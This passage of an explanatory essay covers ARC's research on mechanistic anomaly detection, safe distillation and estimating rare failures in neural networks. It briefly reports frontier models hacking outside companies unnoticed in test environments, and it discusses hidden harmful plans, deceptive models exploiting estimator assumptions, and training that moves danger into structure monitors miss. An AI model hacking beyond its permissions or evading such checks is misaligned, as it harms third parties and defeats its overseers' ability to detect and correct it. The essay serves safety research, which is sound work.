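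This works only if we can reliably bound how much bad behavior the trusted data contains, and developers can misjudge what happens in their own tests. In 2026, some frontier models in poorly supervised test environments hacked outside companies, and their developers did not notice for weeks. If a developer included runs like these among the trusted examples, the explanation of normal behavior would also cover real break-ins.

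The check could also reject good behavior that is new. If the trusted data contained no attempted thefts, a defense against a thief would be an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC considers this a more serious problem than false alarms on ordinary inputs. It proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe for any reason, that one fact explains both the picture and the weight, whereas someone who steals it has to fake the two readings separately. The check would therefore accept a new defense if it affected both sensors by keeping the diamond safe.

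This helps with simple tampering, but an accomplice hired to fake both readings would also be a common cause. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes how honest and faked readings differ in origin, but leaves open whether that difference is enough to rule out tampering.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors that use the internal activations of language models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked on all of them, and they were not ready for high-stakes use. These detectors did not use heuristic explanations, so the result shows that the task is hard but does not test the solution proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2026, ARC described the same-reason check as an optional part of its plan and "mostly on the back burner", and nobody had yet stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

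### Predicting what a trusted model would do

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues describe a more precisely defined problem, safe distillation. Suppose we trust a slow network $s$, and a fast network $f$ gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs. We don't know whether $f$ will still agree with $s$ on unfamiliar inputs. We first look for arguments $\Pi$ that explain the agreement, so that

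$$G\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[\lVert f(x) - s(x) \rVert^2\bigr] \,\big|\, \Pi\bigr)$$

is small. For a new input $x^*$, we run only $f$, record its activations, and compute

$$G\bigl(s(x^*) \mid \Pi, \text{the record of } f \text{ on } x^*\bigr).$$

This gives us an estimate of the trusted network's answer without running it.

For example, let $f(x) = x$ and $s(x) = |x|$, and suppose all the training inputs are positive. The two functions agree on these inputs because a positive number equals its absolute value. The recorded reason does not apply to the input −3, so the estimator should not use $f(-3) = -3$ as its estimate of $s(-3)$. With a further argument about negative numbers, it could return the correct answer, 3.

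Unlike the same-reason check, this problem does not require defining an unusual reason, because we can run $s$ to find the right answer. But it requires an explanation that connects two networks, even if they share no intermediate steps. Suppose one program chooses chess moves by searching every possible continuation to the end, while another recognizes promising positions. They may often choose the same move because both play well, even though their calculations don't correspond. An explanation of their agreement would have to show why the patterns the second program recognizes lead to winning moves. If the trusted model also searched the web, the explanation would have to account for what it found there.

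### Whether an overturnable conclusion is good enough

Presuming independence is riskier when a person or a training process has selected the parts to work together. In the earlier example, 20 conditions with a probability of 1/100 each gave an estimated risk of $10^{-40}$. But suppose a single hidden plan causes all 20, and the plan is active on one input in 100. The true risk is then 1/100, and an estimate that misses this common cause is too low by a factor of $10^{38}$, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

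Training a network to lower its estimated risk could make the estimate less reliable. Suppose one network in 1,000 is dangerous, and an estimator detects 99% of the dangerous ones. If we discard every network it flags, about one in 100,000 of those left is dangerous. But if we use gradient descent to change a network until its estimated risk is low, we may remove the danger or shift it into structure that the estimator misses. We can infer little from the 99% detection rate about networks trained this way.

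The search for an explanation can also result in cherry-picked arguments that lower the estimate, a problem the Alignment Research Center lists as open. Such mistakes would be hard to discover for very rare failures, because we can't check an estimated risk of $10^{-12}$ by running the network, as we can an estimated accuracy of 95%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly proposes building the explanation during training, so that it would record a hidden plan as the plan develops. ARC also wants to divide a network into pieces that are each too simple to contain a harmful plan and that cannot work together to carry one out. Its estimators must never rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, because a deceptive model would exploit it.

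The practical alternatives to heuristic explanations can be overturned too. If testers find no dangerous inputs and conclude that a model is safe, one new input can refute that conclusion. Proofs would avoid this weakness, but useful proofs for large networks are not expected soon. A heuristic estimate could therefore add valuable evidence, especially about failures that testers cannot trigger.

It would not yet be strong enough to rely on alone, because nobody has shown that the estimator still works for a network with substantial learned structure when training favors networks that exploit its mistakes. The answer based on recording structure during training also depends on a method that does not yet exist.

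Hilton thinks the best case for the research is the more limited goal of a formal framework that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. Even if this plan fails, he expects such a framework to be useful for something, just as a complete human-readable account of a network would be. He sees rare-failure estimation and the same-reason check as ways to test and refine the idea, and says the plans for them may change.
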